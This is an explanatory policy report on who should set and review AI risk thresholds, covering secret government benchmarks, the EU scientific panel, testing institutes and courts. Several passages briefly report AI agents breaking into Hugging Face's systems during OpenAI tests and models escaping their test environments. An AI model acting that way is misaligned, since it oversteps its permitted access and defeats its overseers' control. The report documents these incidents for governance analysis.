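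A crude trigger is acceptable when crossing it only starts a review, but it could still miss a dangerous model. The government would need a way to call in such a model for review, as the Commission can. De Mooy's version therefore adds tests for dangerous capabilities and checks for important changes after training.

The export rules set public thresholds, but they also let the government send a confidential letter to a single company, and the government used that power to take Fable 5 offline. A public trigger would give developers little certainty if officials could still bypass it whenever they liked. Officials would need to give written reasons for any exception and allow an appeal.

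De Mooy wants both, with redactions for security. She would also allow a model's release by default when the review period ends, unless the government invokes a specific legal power. This would stop officials from delaying a model by not deciding. But an understaffed agency could then let a dangerous model through by missing a deadline, so the default is safe only if the agency has enough staff and a lawful way to stop a release.

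### Revising a line that nobody can see

A secret threshold should be the easiest kind to update. The NSA director could change the benchmark the week after a new model appeared, without the months of procedure that the EU or California would need. The order directs the agencies to "develop and maintain" the benchmarking process, which implies updates, but it sets no date for them.

But nobody outside the government can tell whether those updates happen. The EU's figure is public, so experts and governments have been able to see that it is out of date and complain. If the NSA's threshold went out of date, few people would know enough to complain.

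Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether the agency treats similar models alike. Suppose the NSA labels one company's model in September and clears a rival's in November. The second model may be less capable, or the agency may have raised the threshold, either because hacking tools have improved generally or to spare the rival. Outsiders could not tell which explanation was true, so the first company could not show that it had been treated unfairly.

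De Mooy recommends annual statistics on reviews, but these would help only partly. If the share of models with the label rose from a fifth to a half, readers couldn't tell whether the models had improved or the threshold had dropped. The NSA could address this by publishing the date of each threshold change and whether it made the threshold stricter or looser, while giving the old and new figures to the congressional intelligence committees. An adversary would learn very little from the published information, and developers would at least know when an earlier ruling on one of their models no longer indicated how the next would be judged.

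## Expert bodies that advise or decide

The NSA has the skills to test AI models, but it works in secret and has its own uses for what it learns. Independent scientists could do some of the same work in public. Their influence depends on how far a government is bound by their findings, which can range from not at all to having to adopt the threshold they choose.

### From advice to decision

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set up a panel of 40 AI experts that can only advise. The UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the panel's first brief, which examined an incident from that summer. While OpenAI was testing AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel concluded that stopping this attack did not guarantee that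 people could control more capable agents. Governments do not have to reply to the brief or change any threshold because of it.

Some governments must give reasons when they reject expert advice. The UK's Climate Change Committee recommends carbon budgets, which cap the country's greenhouse gas emissions over five years. Under the Climate Change Act 2008, ministers who set a different figure must publish their reasons. The US Environmental Protection Agency must also explain any departure from its science committee's advice on air-quality limits. Ministers can still choose a worse figure, but voters can see that ministers chose it against expert advice.

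The EU's scientific panel on AI can formally warn the Commission's AI Office about a model, and the Office must then decide whether to act.

Experts have the most power when they set the number themselves, as the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee does with interest rates. The government sets an inflation target, and the committee votes on the interest rate it thinks will meet that target. Five of its nine members are Bank officials, and the chancellor, Britain's finance minister, appoints the other four from outside the Bank.

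The government also chooses how to measure inflation. In December 2003 it switched to a different price index and changed the target from 2.5% to 2%. It tells the committee to treat inflation below the target as seriously as inflation above it. When inflation is more than one percentage point off target, the governor has to explain why in an open letter to the chancellor. In extreme circumstances the Treasury can take back control of interest rates.

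If this approach were applied to AI, elected politicians would choose a tolerable level of risk, and a committee of experts would set and revise the threshold that keeps models within it. No AI law yet gives independent experts that much power.

### The EU's scientific panel

The European Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). That was ten months after the duties on general-purpose models began to apply and two months before the Commission could enforce them. Applications had closed the previous September, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), so choosing the members took more than eight months. Members serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew.

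The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the rules for selecting the panel. Each EU country, as well as Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, should have one to three members if suitable people apply. At least four-fifths of the panel must come from these countries. If two candidates are equally qualified, the Commission must prefer the one from the underrepresented gender.

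*Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (Zenner, 2025) reports that national governments pressed for the quotas. Kai Zenner, who works for a member of the European Parliament, doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus could each supply an expert on the most advanced models. He wanted the Commission to look for people who had tested such models from outside the companies that built them.

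The European Commission's published list of panel members includes at least one from every EU country and 11 from outside the quota area. Among them are Yoshua Bengio, Markus Anderljung and Miles Brundage, who have all worked on frontier AI policy for years. The panel looks more specialized than Zenner feared, though nobody outside the Commission can tell whether the quotas kept out stronger candidates.

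The panel advises on how to evaluate models and on which ones pose a systemic risk. It has no vote on the 10^25 FLOP threshold, which the Commission changes by delegated act.

### What a qualified alert does

Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can issue a formal warning, called a qualified alert, if it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk. The second ground lets the panel flag a dangerous model that falls below the compute threshold. The alert must state the facts and the panel's reasons, and a majority of all members (31 votes) must support it.

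The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to close the alert or start acting on it by demanding documents, evaluating the model or requesting corrective measures. The two weeks begin only once the alert is complete, and the Office can ask for more information before it decides. Under Article 90, the Commission "may" use its powers, so the Office must make a decision on the alert but doesn't have to investigate.

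The regulation requires the AI Office to give the panel its reasons if it refuses to request information from a company on the panel's behalf, but does not require it to give reasons for closing an alert. On this point the panel is in a weaker position than the UK's Climate Change Committee. This would be easy to fix by requiring the Office to publish its reasons, with any trade secrets removed.

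Getting evidence for an alert may also be difficult. A request for company documents needs the support of a third of the members, and the AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate. Only the member leading the task and two colleagues may see the documents. If an alert relied on them, at least 28 of the 31 members voting for it would not have read them. The panel can avoid this problem when public evidence is enough to justify a suspicion.

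The rules on pay are a smaller obstacle. Panel members receive a fee for leading or contributing to tasks the AI Office requests. They can also prepare an alert on their own initiative, but apparently without a fee, so the panel's most independent work depends on members working unpaid.

### The panel's first cases

On 9 October 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, called a special meeting of the panel to discuss recent incidents in which developers had lost control of models, how well people can monitor what models are doing, and AI that improves itself. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported that, following the panel's advice, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their security, their use of outside evaluators and how they monitor models in use.

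The Office sent both companies more specific questions on 6 November. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that it did so because the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, even though the companies had reported incidents as the law requires. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

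The panel helped write the questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The questions covered every case in which a model had broken out of its test environment, whether each case had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and safety practices. The panel met again on 23 November, in person for the first time, and began planning work on evaluations, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The Commission's account does not mention a qualified alert or the compute threshold.

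So far, the panel seems to have exerted its influence by helping the AI Office, without using its formal power. This is probably a good use of a new panel, because a specialist can spot an evasive answer that an official might accept. But it also means that the Commission largely chooses the subjects the panel works on, and if the Commission wanted to ignore the panel, the panel would need to issue alerts to have influence.

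Expertise also can't resolve one of the main disputes about these incidents. Punto Informatico reports that some lawyers think the AI Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. A court may have to decide which reading is right.

### Technical skill without legal power

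After Anthropic announced its Mythos Preview model in April 2026, the EU had a law on frontier AI but no access to the model, despite four or five meetings between the Commission and Anthropic. Only the UK's AI Security Institute, which has no regulatory powers, had tested the model directly, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI had offered access to one of its own models, but the Commission could not compel access.

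The enforcement powers of the European Commission's AI Office took effect in August. The Office has 140 staff, 40 of whom work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

The US equivalent of the UK institute is CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which the Trump administration recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put the UK institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* gives CAISI's budget as $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's. The estimates differ mainly because Transformer counts half of a $10 million loan as CAISI funding. Both imply a UK budget of roughly $80 million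 to $90 million.

Neither body can make a company do anything, but the UK institute appears to have had more effect. OpenAI's published report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the institute found but none that the American centre found. The centre may have found some and reported them privately, since the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments in June.

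The centre's findings seem to have had little influence on the US government's decision to take Fable 5 offline. The centre had apparently tested the model days earlier, and its director, Chris Fall, had been briefed on the model's capabilities. Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. A technical finding helped start the affair, but it came from Amazon's researchers, not the government's specialists.

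The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Fall then resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*), and the centre has had no permanent head since.

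In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Supporters of closer ties told the Associated Press that the centre could gain prominence and perhaps money. Critics feared that the White House could alter or suppress the centre's findings. Both may be right. Officials are more likely to listen to testers who work in the White House, but the public has less reason to believe those testers' reports, particularly if nobody publishes them.

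The UK institute's influence has its own weak points. It relies partly on personal connections. For example, its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. The institute's access also depends on American companies and the American government. Anthropic stopped UK officials from reviewing Mythos 5.1 because the White House asked in September that new models be withheld from the institute, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*.

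Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* reported on 11 October that Washington had dropped the request after a British minister lobbied against it. The institute had lost its chance to test a major model before release and had no legal right to object. A regulator that relied on such an institute to apply a binding threshold would need a law giving the testers access.

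### What specialists think

In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked specialists who should set thresholds and which kinds to use. The researchers, from the University of Oxford, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the OECD, invited 268 members of the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 other AI researchers in autumn 2024. Of these 379 people, 166 took part, in similar numbers from universities, government, business and civil society.

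They rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), though they could skip any of them. These were the average scores on the two main questions:

| Question | Answer | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Who should set thresholds? | Panels of stakeholders | 1.08 |
| | Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| | Governments alone | −0.42 |
| | AI companies alone for now, governments later | −1.03 |
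| | AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| Which thresholds should exist? | Capability thresholds | 1.13 |
| | Risk thresholds | 1.07 |
| | Red lines (abilities that no safeguard makes acceptable) | 1.01 |
| | Compute thresholds | 0.28 |

Respondents preferred panels that would include governments, companies, academics, civil society and people AI could harm. No such panel currently sets a binding AI threshold. In California, companies write the capability thresholds, which is much closer to the options respondents disliked.

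The statement that some thresholds should use training compute also drew the most disagreement in the survey. The standard deviation was 0.97, slightly less than one step on the five-point scale, so respondents did not split into two opposing camps. They agreed fairly strongly (1.20) that compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable, and more mildly (0.68) that it could identify models needing a closer look, which is how existing laws mostly use it.

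People from business were less supportive of using compute to pick out models for scrutiny, averaging −0.17 against 0.79 for everyone else. They were also less supportive of making companies notify an independent public body after crossing a capability threshold, averaging 0.5 against 1.33. The business group was probably small, since all its reported averages are multiples of one twelfth, which suggests 12 or 24 people.

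The survey has other limits. More than half of the people invited didn't take part, and almost a third of those who gave a location lived in the United States. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that asking so many questions about thresholds may have implied that thresholds are desirable. The answers also predate all the state laws on frontier AI.

A bigger difficulty is that "setting a threshold" combines choosing a tolerable risk with choosing a number on a test. Respondents who wanted parliament to choose the risk and scientists to choose the number had no option for that. In the closest option, governments set outer bounds and companies set individual thresholds within them, and respondents were neutral about it.

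### Can experts set the number if others set the risk?

How much risk to tolerate is a value judgement, so a virologist has no better claim to decide it than any other member of the public. The survey offers some support for critics of expert rule. Respondents wanted input from academics (1.43) much more than from the public (0.66), and some argued that the public lacks technical knowledge. A lack of technical knowledge is a good reason not to ask the public to design a test, but it has little to do with how much risk people are willing to accept.

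Defenders of expert committees can answer that the Bank of England's committee doesn't choose the inflation target either. In the earlier invented example, parliament could limit the risk to 1 in 1,000 a year and leave the experts to work out the 50% cut-off and lower it to 30% for safety. If somebody found a better way of drawing out models' abilities in March, the committee could lower the cut-off again in April without a vote in parliament, because the risk parliament was willing to tolerate would be the same.

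This answer works only if parliament specifies more than current AI laws do. The three state laws set no acceptable probability of catastrophe, so a committee applying them would have to choose one itself. Parliament would also need to specify how to handle uncertainty. A committee might estimate that a model's risk is below the limit but see a 20% chance that it is above. For inflation, the British government tells the Bank of England's committee that misses in either direction are equally bad. For AI, a legislature would probably want to treat a missed danger as worse than a false alarm, and it should say roughly how much worse.

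The comparison with central banks is weakest on feedback. Inflation figures come out every month, so the public soon finds out if a central bank has misjudged. Suppose an AI committee that was meant to keep the risk of catastrophe below 1 in 10,000 a year mistakenly let it rise to 1 in 1,000. There would still be about a 99% chance of no catastrophe in the next ten years, in which case the committee would appear to have done its job. Outsiders would have to judge the committee by its reasoning and by whether its smaller predictions came true, so it would have to publish its reasoning and predictions wherever security allowed.

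The central bank model is more promising for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, because a committee could check its cyberattack forecasts against real losses. A threshold for biological weapons would depend much more on members' guesses, which may differ with how cautious they are, even when they have read the same studies. For biological weapons, the Climate Change Committee may be the better model. Experts would recommend a threshold, and ministers would have to adopt it or publish their reasons for choosing another.

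### Experts with ties to the companies

Survey respondents agreed that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54), the second-strongest agreement among the 98 statements. These conflicts are hard to avoid in this field because companies employ many of the people who understand the most capable models and want to hire many of the rest.

During their term, EU panel members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must publish their interests and any relevant interests of close relatives, and the AI Office can dismiss anyone who breaks the rules. The regulation sets no waiting period before or after the term. Former employees of AI companies aren't necessarily lenient. Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI until 2024, has since argued for independent audits of AI companies. The prospect of a future job may be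 a stronger temptation to leniency, as it is for regulators.

In the US, Paul Christiano has current ties to both the American centre and OpenAI. He was the centre's head of safety from 2024 to 2026 and still advises it, according to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). He also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on its committee overseeing safety and security at OpenAI. In his lectures in November 2026, he put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if developers built AI as fast as they could, and he called for a slowdown. Even so, if the centre judged an OpenAI model to be safer than a competitor's, the competitor could reasonably ask what part he had played.

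Banning everyone with such ties would remove much of the relevant knowledge. Evaluators who test models for developers have the experience that Zenner wanted on the EU panel, and some of them may have contracts that rule them out. A milder rule would keep members off cases that involve their own ties, and the Commission already has to consider conflicts when it assigns tasks. But an alert needs a majority of all the members, so it would still take 31 votes if several stepped aside, and each absence would have the same effect as a vote against. Requiring a majority of only the members free to vote would solve this.

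Experts can also become too close to the regulator. The Commission appoints the panel's members, decides whether to renew their terms, and chooses the chair on the panel's recommendation. A member who wants a second term may hesitate to criticise how the AI Office handled an alert. A longer, non-renewable term would remove that worry, but it would also keep members in place as their knowledge became outdated.

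Company scientists can contribute without having a vote. If at least three panel members ask, the chair can arrange a hearing to put outsiders' evidence on the public record, and the Commission must publish who took part and what the panel concluded. At the hearing, a developer's researchers could explain why a test understates or exaggerates what a model can do, and independent members could question them before deciding how much to believe.

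## Courts and appeal tribunals

Regulators and expert committees make mistakes, and a developer that disagrees with a decision about its model will want someone else, such as a court or specialist tribunal, to review it. That body could strike down the threshold and leave the regulator to write another, accept the threshold but correct how the regulator applied it to one model, or set a new threshold itself.

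These powers require very different amounts of technical knowledge. A judge can see that a regulator ignored an important study without knowing what the right threshold would have been. Courts therefore strike down thresholds and correct individual decisions fairly often, but they seldom set a threshold themselves.

### Legality review and merits review

In a legality review, judges ask whether the regulator had the power to make the decision, followed the required procedure and gave reasons that fit the evidence. In a merits review, a tribunal asks whether the decision was right and can replace it with its own.

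Suppose a regulator sets a cut-off of 40% on a test and designates a model that scored 42%. The developer objects that chance could have added a few points. A court reviewing legality would check whether the regulator had considered this objection and answered it sensibly. If so, the designation would stand, even if the judges would have wanted a second test. A merits tribunal could order a second test and decide whether the model is above the cut-off.

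A court that finds a legal error normally sends the decision back to the regulator, which may then make the same decision again with better reasons. A developer can therefore win in court and still have its model designated.

Under the AI Act, EU judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine that the European Commission imposes on a developer. When the Commission designates a model as posing a systemic risk, they review only the legality of that decision, so a company can get only a limited review of whether its model poses such a risk.

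Someone must also decide whether the developer has to comply while the case is pending. A challenge in the EU courts does not automatically suspend a decision, but a judge can suspend it if the developer has a plausible case and would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm. American courts apply a similar test. Suspension matters for AI because developers replace their models quickly. If a decision stays in force during an 18-month case, the developer may win after it has stopped selling the model. If every appeal suspends the decision, a developer can delay compliance for 18 months by bringing a weak case.

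Whether a threshold's requirements should stay in force during an appeal depends on what the threshold triggers. Testing duties should usually continue, because an unnecessary test costs a developer relatively little. A judge should be able to suspend an order that keeps a product off the market, but would have to be more careful if the developer planned to publish the model's weights.

### A developer's route through the EU system

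A developer whose model crosses 10^25 FLOP can first object in its notification to the Commission by arguing that the model is an exception. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer and does not suspend the developer's duties in the meantime.

A developer whose model the Commission has designated individually can later ask for a reassessment. According to the text published by the European Commission, the developer must wait at least six months and give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the designation. The Commission must take the request into account but can choose whether to reassess the model. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again.

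This procedure suits a model that other models have overtaken. It does little for a developer that thinks the Commission originally misread the evidence, because that objection isn't new. The text also doesn't extend it to a developer whose model crossed the compute threshold and whose initial arguments the Commission rejected, so both kinds of developer would have to go to court.

A developer would have two months to challenge a Commission decision in the General Court, the lower of the two main EU courts. The court can annul a decision if the Commission lacked the power to make it, broke an essential procedural rule, misapplied the law or misused its powers. The losing side can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. A developer could also argue that the 10^25 figure is itself unlawful, but Parliament and the Council wrote that figure into the Act, and EU judges give lawmakers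 wide latitude.

The judges also defer to regulators on science. In a November 2025 judgment reproduced by Lexploria, the General Court said that the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) has broad discretion in complex scientific and technical assessments. In support, it cited a case about coal tar pitch, a material used to make industrial electrodes, but that case also shows that this discretion has limits.

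In 2013 the Commission classified the pitch as toxic to aquatic life by adding up the toxicity of its components. Those components made up 9.2% of the pitch, but at most 0.0014% of the pitch dissolves in water. The General Court annulled the classification in 2015 because the Commission had not properly taken this low solubility into account, and the Court of Justice rejected the Commission's appeal in 2017. The judges did not need to work out how toxic the pitch was to find that the Commission had left out an important factor.

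Courts could catch a similar mistake about an AI model. If the Commission designated a model because it scored highly on a test, and ignored evidence that the test questions had been in its training data, a court could annul the designation without deciding how capable the model was. But the coal tar case took four years, and few AI models stay on sale that long.

### A tribunal with a scientist on it

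REACH, the EU's chemicals law, requires companies to supply safety data about their products, and the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) can order further tests. A company that objects to an order can take it to a tribunal, the agency's Board of Appeal, before going to court. *Advancing REACH* (Führ, Schenten and colleagues, 2021), a report for the German Environment Agency, explains that one of the Board's main purposes is to protect companies more quickly and effectively than the EU courts could.

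The Board is independent, although it belongs to ECHA. It has three members, two lawyers and one technical specialist, and can use any power that ECHA has. In a 2019 case about the substance BENPAT, the General Court ruled that the Board doesn't have to repeat ECHA's whole assessment. But it must examine a company's scientific objections properly, and can't limit itself to obvious errors as a court might. Its review therefore falls somewhere between legality review and merits review.

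The Board is a useful model for AI because it handles much the same kind of dispute. A chemical company arguing that it shouldn't have to run a test is in a similar position to a developer arguing that it shouldn't have to evaluate its model. The Board corrects how ECHA applies the law to one substance, but it doesn't set general limits on exposure.

ECHA's Board of Appeal hasn't been very fast. Führ and colleagues found that a notable number of cases took up to two years from ECHA's decision. In one case, ECHA sent a company its draft decision in November 2013 and the Board ruled in October 2020, though the appeal took only about 20 months of that time. A more recent case, numbered among the 2024 appeals, ended in May 2026. According to Freyr Solutions (2026), the Board ruled that ECHA had no legal basis for demanding a particular study of how a substance affects the developing nervous system.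 An ordinary court could also have answered that question of law.

According to ECHA, the company does not have to comply with the decision during an appeal. Because this suspension is automatic, a company that wants to delay an expensive test has a reason to appeal even if it expects to lose. Führ and colleagues recommend letting the Board decide when to suspend a decision, as the EU courts do. The case for that change would be even stronger for AI, because a two-year suspension could outlast the model and the test might never happen.

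The Board's small size also causes problems. A 2018 review of REACH, quoted by ECHA, called the Board "a vulnerable body" that depends on its members' performance and on how well they get on. The review also recommended that the Board's staff give it more scientific help, because the law allows only one technically qualified member. An AI tribunal built the same way would need one person to understand cyberattacks, virology and the statistics of testing.

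### How American courts review an agency's number

Federal judges in the United States set aside an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The Supreme Court explained this standard in *State Farm* (1983), a case about car safety rules. An agency fails the test, which lawyers call reasoned-decision review, if it relies on factors that Congress didn't intend it to consider, ignores an important aspect of the problem, or gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence or is too implausible to be a product of expertise.

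The requirement applies to agencies but not to legislatures. California's lawmakers never had to justify their threshold of 10^26 operations to a judge. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary of commerce would have to justify any change to the same figure. The bill directs the under secretary to take account of improvements in algorithms, so a court could throw out a new threshold if the explanation for it didn't mention them. Letting a regulator revise a threshold therefore makes it easier to update but also easier to challenge.

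Judges are most lenient when an agency has to predict something that nobody can yet observe. In *Baltimore Gas* (1983), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule on the permanent storage of nuclear waste. The rule required officials to assume, when deciding whether to license a power plant, that buried waste would release nothing harmful into the environment. No permanent storage site existed, so nobody could test the assumption, but the commission had acknowledged the uncertainty and had made cautious assumptions elsewhere in its calculations. The justices wrote that a court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions within its expertise "at the frontiers of science".

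A threshold for dangerous AI capabilities depends on much the same sort of prediction. *Baltimore Gas* suggests that a court would probably uphold the threshold if the regulator disclosed how uncertain its risk estimates were and explained why it chose that number.

Courts defer much less to agencies on what the law means. For 40 years after the *Chevron* decision of 1984, judges accepted an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous law if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a law means, though they can still consider the agency's view. The Court left deference on facts and policy in place. It also accepted that Congress can give an agency discretion over a particular matter, and judges then check that the agency has stayed within its limits and given reasons.

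This distinction could determine which AI models a law covers. Suppose a federal law counted the compute "used to train" a model, and a developer trained a small model on the answers of a much larger one. Whether the larger model's compute counts is a question about the law's meaning, so a judge would now answer it without having to defer to the regulator. The answer could put the small model over the threshold. The regulator would still largely decide whether 10^26 operations is a good predictor of danger.

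### The benzene case

The US Supreme Court's 1980 ruling on benzene shows what can happen when judges strike down a numerical limit. Heavy exposure to benzene, a chemical found in petrol and widely used in industry, causes leukaemia. In February 1978, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million (ppm) to 1 ppm, averaged over an eight-hour day.

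The evidence of leukaemia came mostly from workers who had breathed much more than 10 ppm. OSHA did not estimate how many deaths the lower limit would prevent. It reasoned that nobody had shown any level of exposure to a carcinogen to be safe, and that the law therefore required the lowest level that industry could feasibly achieve. It estimated that companies would have to spend about $266 million on equipment, around $200 million on running costs in the first year and $34 million a year after that. The limit would lower exposure for about 35,000 workers.

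Oil and chemical companies sued, and a federal appeals court set the new limit aside. The Supreme Court agreed by five votes to four, although no opinion had a majority. The law allowed standards "reasonably necessary or appropriate" to provide safe workplaces, and Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four justices, argued that "safe" did not mean free of all risk. Before tightening a limit, he wrote, OSHA had to show that the existing one probably left workers facing a significant risk, and that a change would reduce it. OSHA had relied on an assumption about carcinogens in general and had never made that finding about benzene at 10 ppm.

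Stevens wrote that a one in a billion chance of fatal cancer from drinking chlorinated water clearly wouldn't be significant, but a reasonable person might well consider a one in a thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol fumes significant. Under the opinion, OSHA didn't have to calculate the risk exactly, and it could make cautious assumptions as long as reputable scientific thinking supported them.

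Justice William Rehnquist, who cast the fifth vote, thought the problem lay with Congress. It had told OSHA to protect workers "to the extent feasible" without deciding how to balance lives against costs, a choice he thought the Constitution required it to make. Most AI laws have a similar gap, since they don't specify a tolerable probability of catastrophe. Courts have rarely struck down laws on this ground, but people who think elected politicians should decide how much risk is acceptable will recognize the objection.

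Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for the four dissenters, accused the plurality of imposing a requirement that Congress had not enacted. When the science is uncertain, the dissenters argued, workers bear the harm of delay while regulators look for proof. OSHA then spent years on a detailed risk assessment, which estimated that a working lifetime at 10 ppm would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, compared with about 10 at 1 ppm. In 1987 OSHA adopted a limit of 1 ppm, the same limit the Court had rejected seven years earlier. Two public health researchers, William Nicholson and Philip Landrigan, later estimated that exposures above 1 ppm between 1978 and 1987 would eventually cause between 30 and 490 deaths.

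The ruling improved OSHA's reasoning. The agency began to publish numerical estimates and came to treat a risk of one in a thousand over a working life as clearly significant. The public could then see what its limits achieved. But the ruling also made revision much slower. In 1989 OSHA tried to update its limits for 428 substances at once, because many of the limits dated from the 1960s. A federal appeals court threw out the whole package in 1992, partly because OSHA had not shown a significant risk for each substance separately. The old limits came back, and many still apply.

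The "significant risk" requirement comes from a workplace safety law, so it would not automatically bind an AI regulator. But a judge could read a similar requirement into the FRONTIER Act's reference to models "presenting catastrophic risk". A regulator could probably meet that requirement for cyberattacks but would find it harder for biological weapons, where it has only expert estimates. The plurality's tolerance of cautious assumptions and *Baltimore Gas* would both help the regulator. Even so, a regulator that expects to lose in court may prefer to keep an outdated threshold.

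### How judges have treated security claims about AI

Two rulings on Anthropic in 2026 give some idea of how judges might review a security agency's decision about a model. They arose from a contract dispute with the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. The department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In March 2026 the department designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

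In the first ruling, on 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found the designation unlawful (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin concluded that openly insisting on contract terms was not such a risk.

Lin also examined the department's reasons closely. The whole justification was a four-page memo that an official wrote one business day after the defence secretary had announced the result. The same official was negotiating the contract with Anthropic, although the department's rules gave the risk assessment to its intelligence chief. The government first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during a military operation, but it dropped that argument, and the record showed that the company had no access to the model once the department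 had installed it. The government asked for great deference to its predictions, in words very close to those of *Baltimore Gas*. Lin replied that even maximum deference couldn't save a prediction of sabotage with no articulable basis.

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. It applied a different law, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the majority counted Anthropic's training of Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but they wrote that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.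 The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law was aimed at hostile or deceptive conduct.

The majority was also more willing to accept the department's predictions. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reported that it found "ample support" for the worry that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage" as expected. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) criticises this part of the ruling, noting that the court relied on cases in which Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic had since resolved them, and on the theoretical possibility that the company could push harmful updates.

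The two courts disagreed about the government's motives too. Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them. The appeals court saw no causal connection, because the company had campaigned for AI safety for years without retaliation. The majority noted, in an opinion quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), that the department acted only when negotiations broke down.

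Much of the difference in outcomes comes from the wording of the two laws, and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law. A legislature that wants judges to check a security agency's decisions about AI should therefore define the danger narrowly and require written evidence. Neither case involved a threshold, and both concerned what the military and its contractors could use. Judges might scrutinize an order more closely if it kept a model from the public.

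The appeals court had refused in April to suspend the designation during the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military technology during a war. It agreed to hear the case quickly, but the ruling still came 200 days after Anthropic filed its petition. By then, the company had released Mythos Preview and Fable 5.

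On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail. Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) thinks this one will probably succeed, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. The designation under the broader law remains in force for now.

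### Should an appellate body choose the number?

Judges have some advantages over every other candidate. Unlike companies, they don't sell models, and unlike the NSA, they don't want early access to them. US federal judges keep their jobs for life, so they don't have to please a president or a future employer. Presidents do choose them, and both judges in the majority in the Anthropic case were Trump nominees, but the dissenter was also a Republican president's nominee.

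Judges also hear both sides and publish their reasons, which can expose a weak argument. The government claimed that Anthropic could shut Claude off, and dropped the claim only after having to defend it in court. Because courts follow precedent, a developer can read an earlier ruling and predict how a judge will treat a similar model, which a secret benchmark does not allow.

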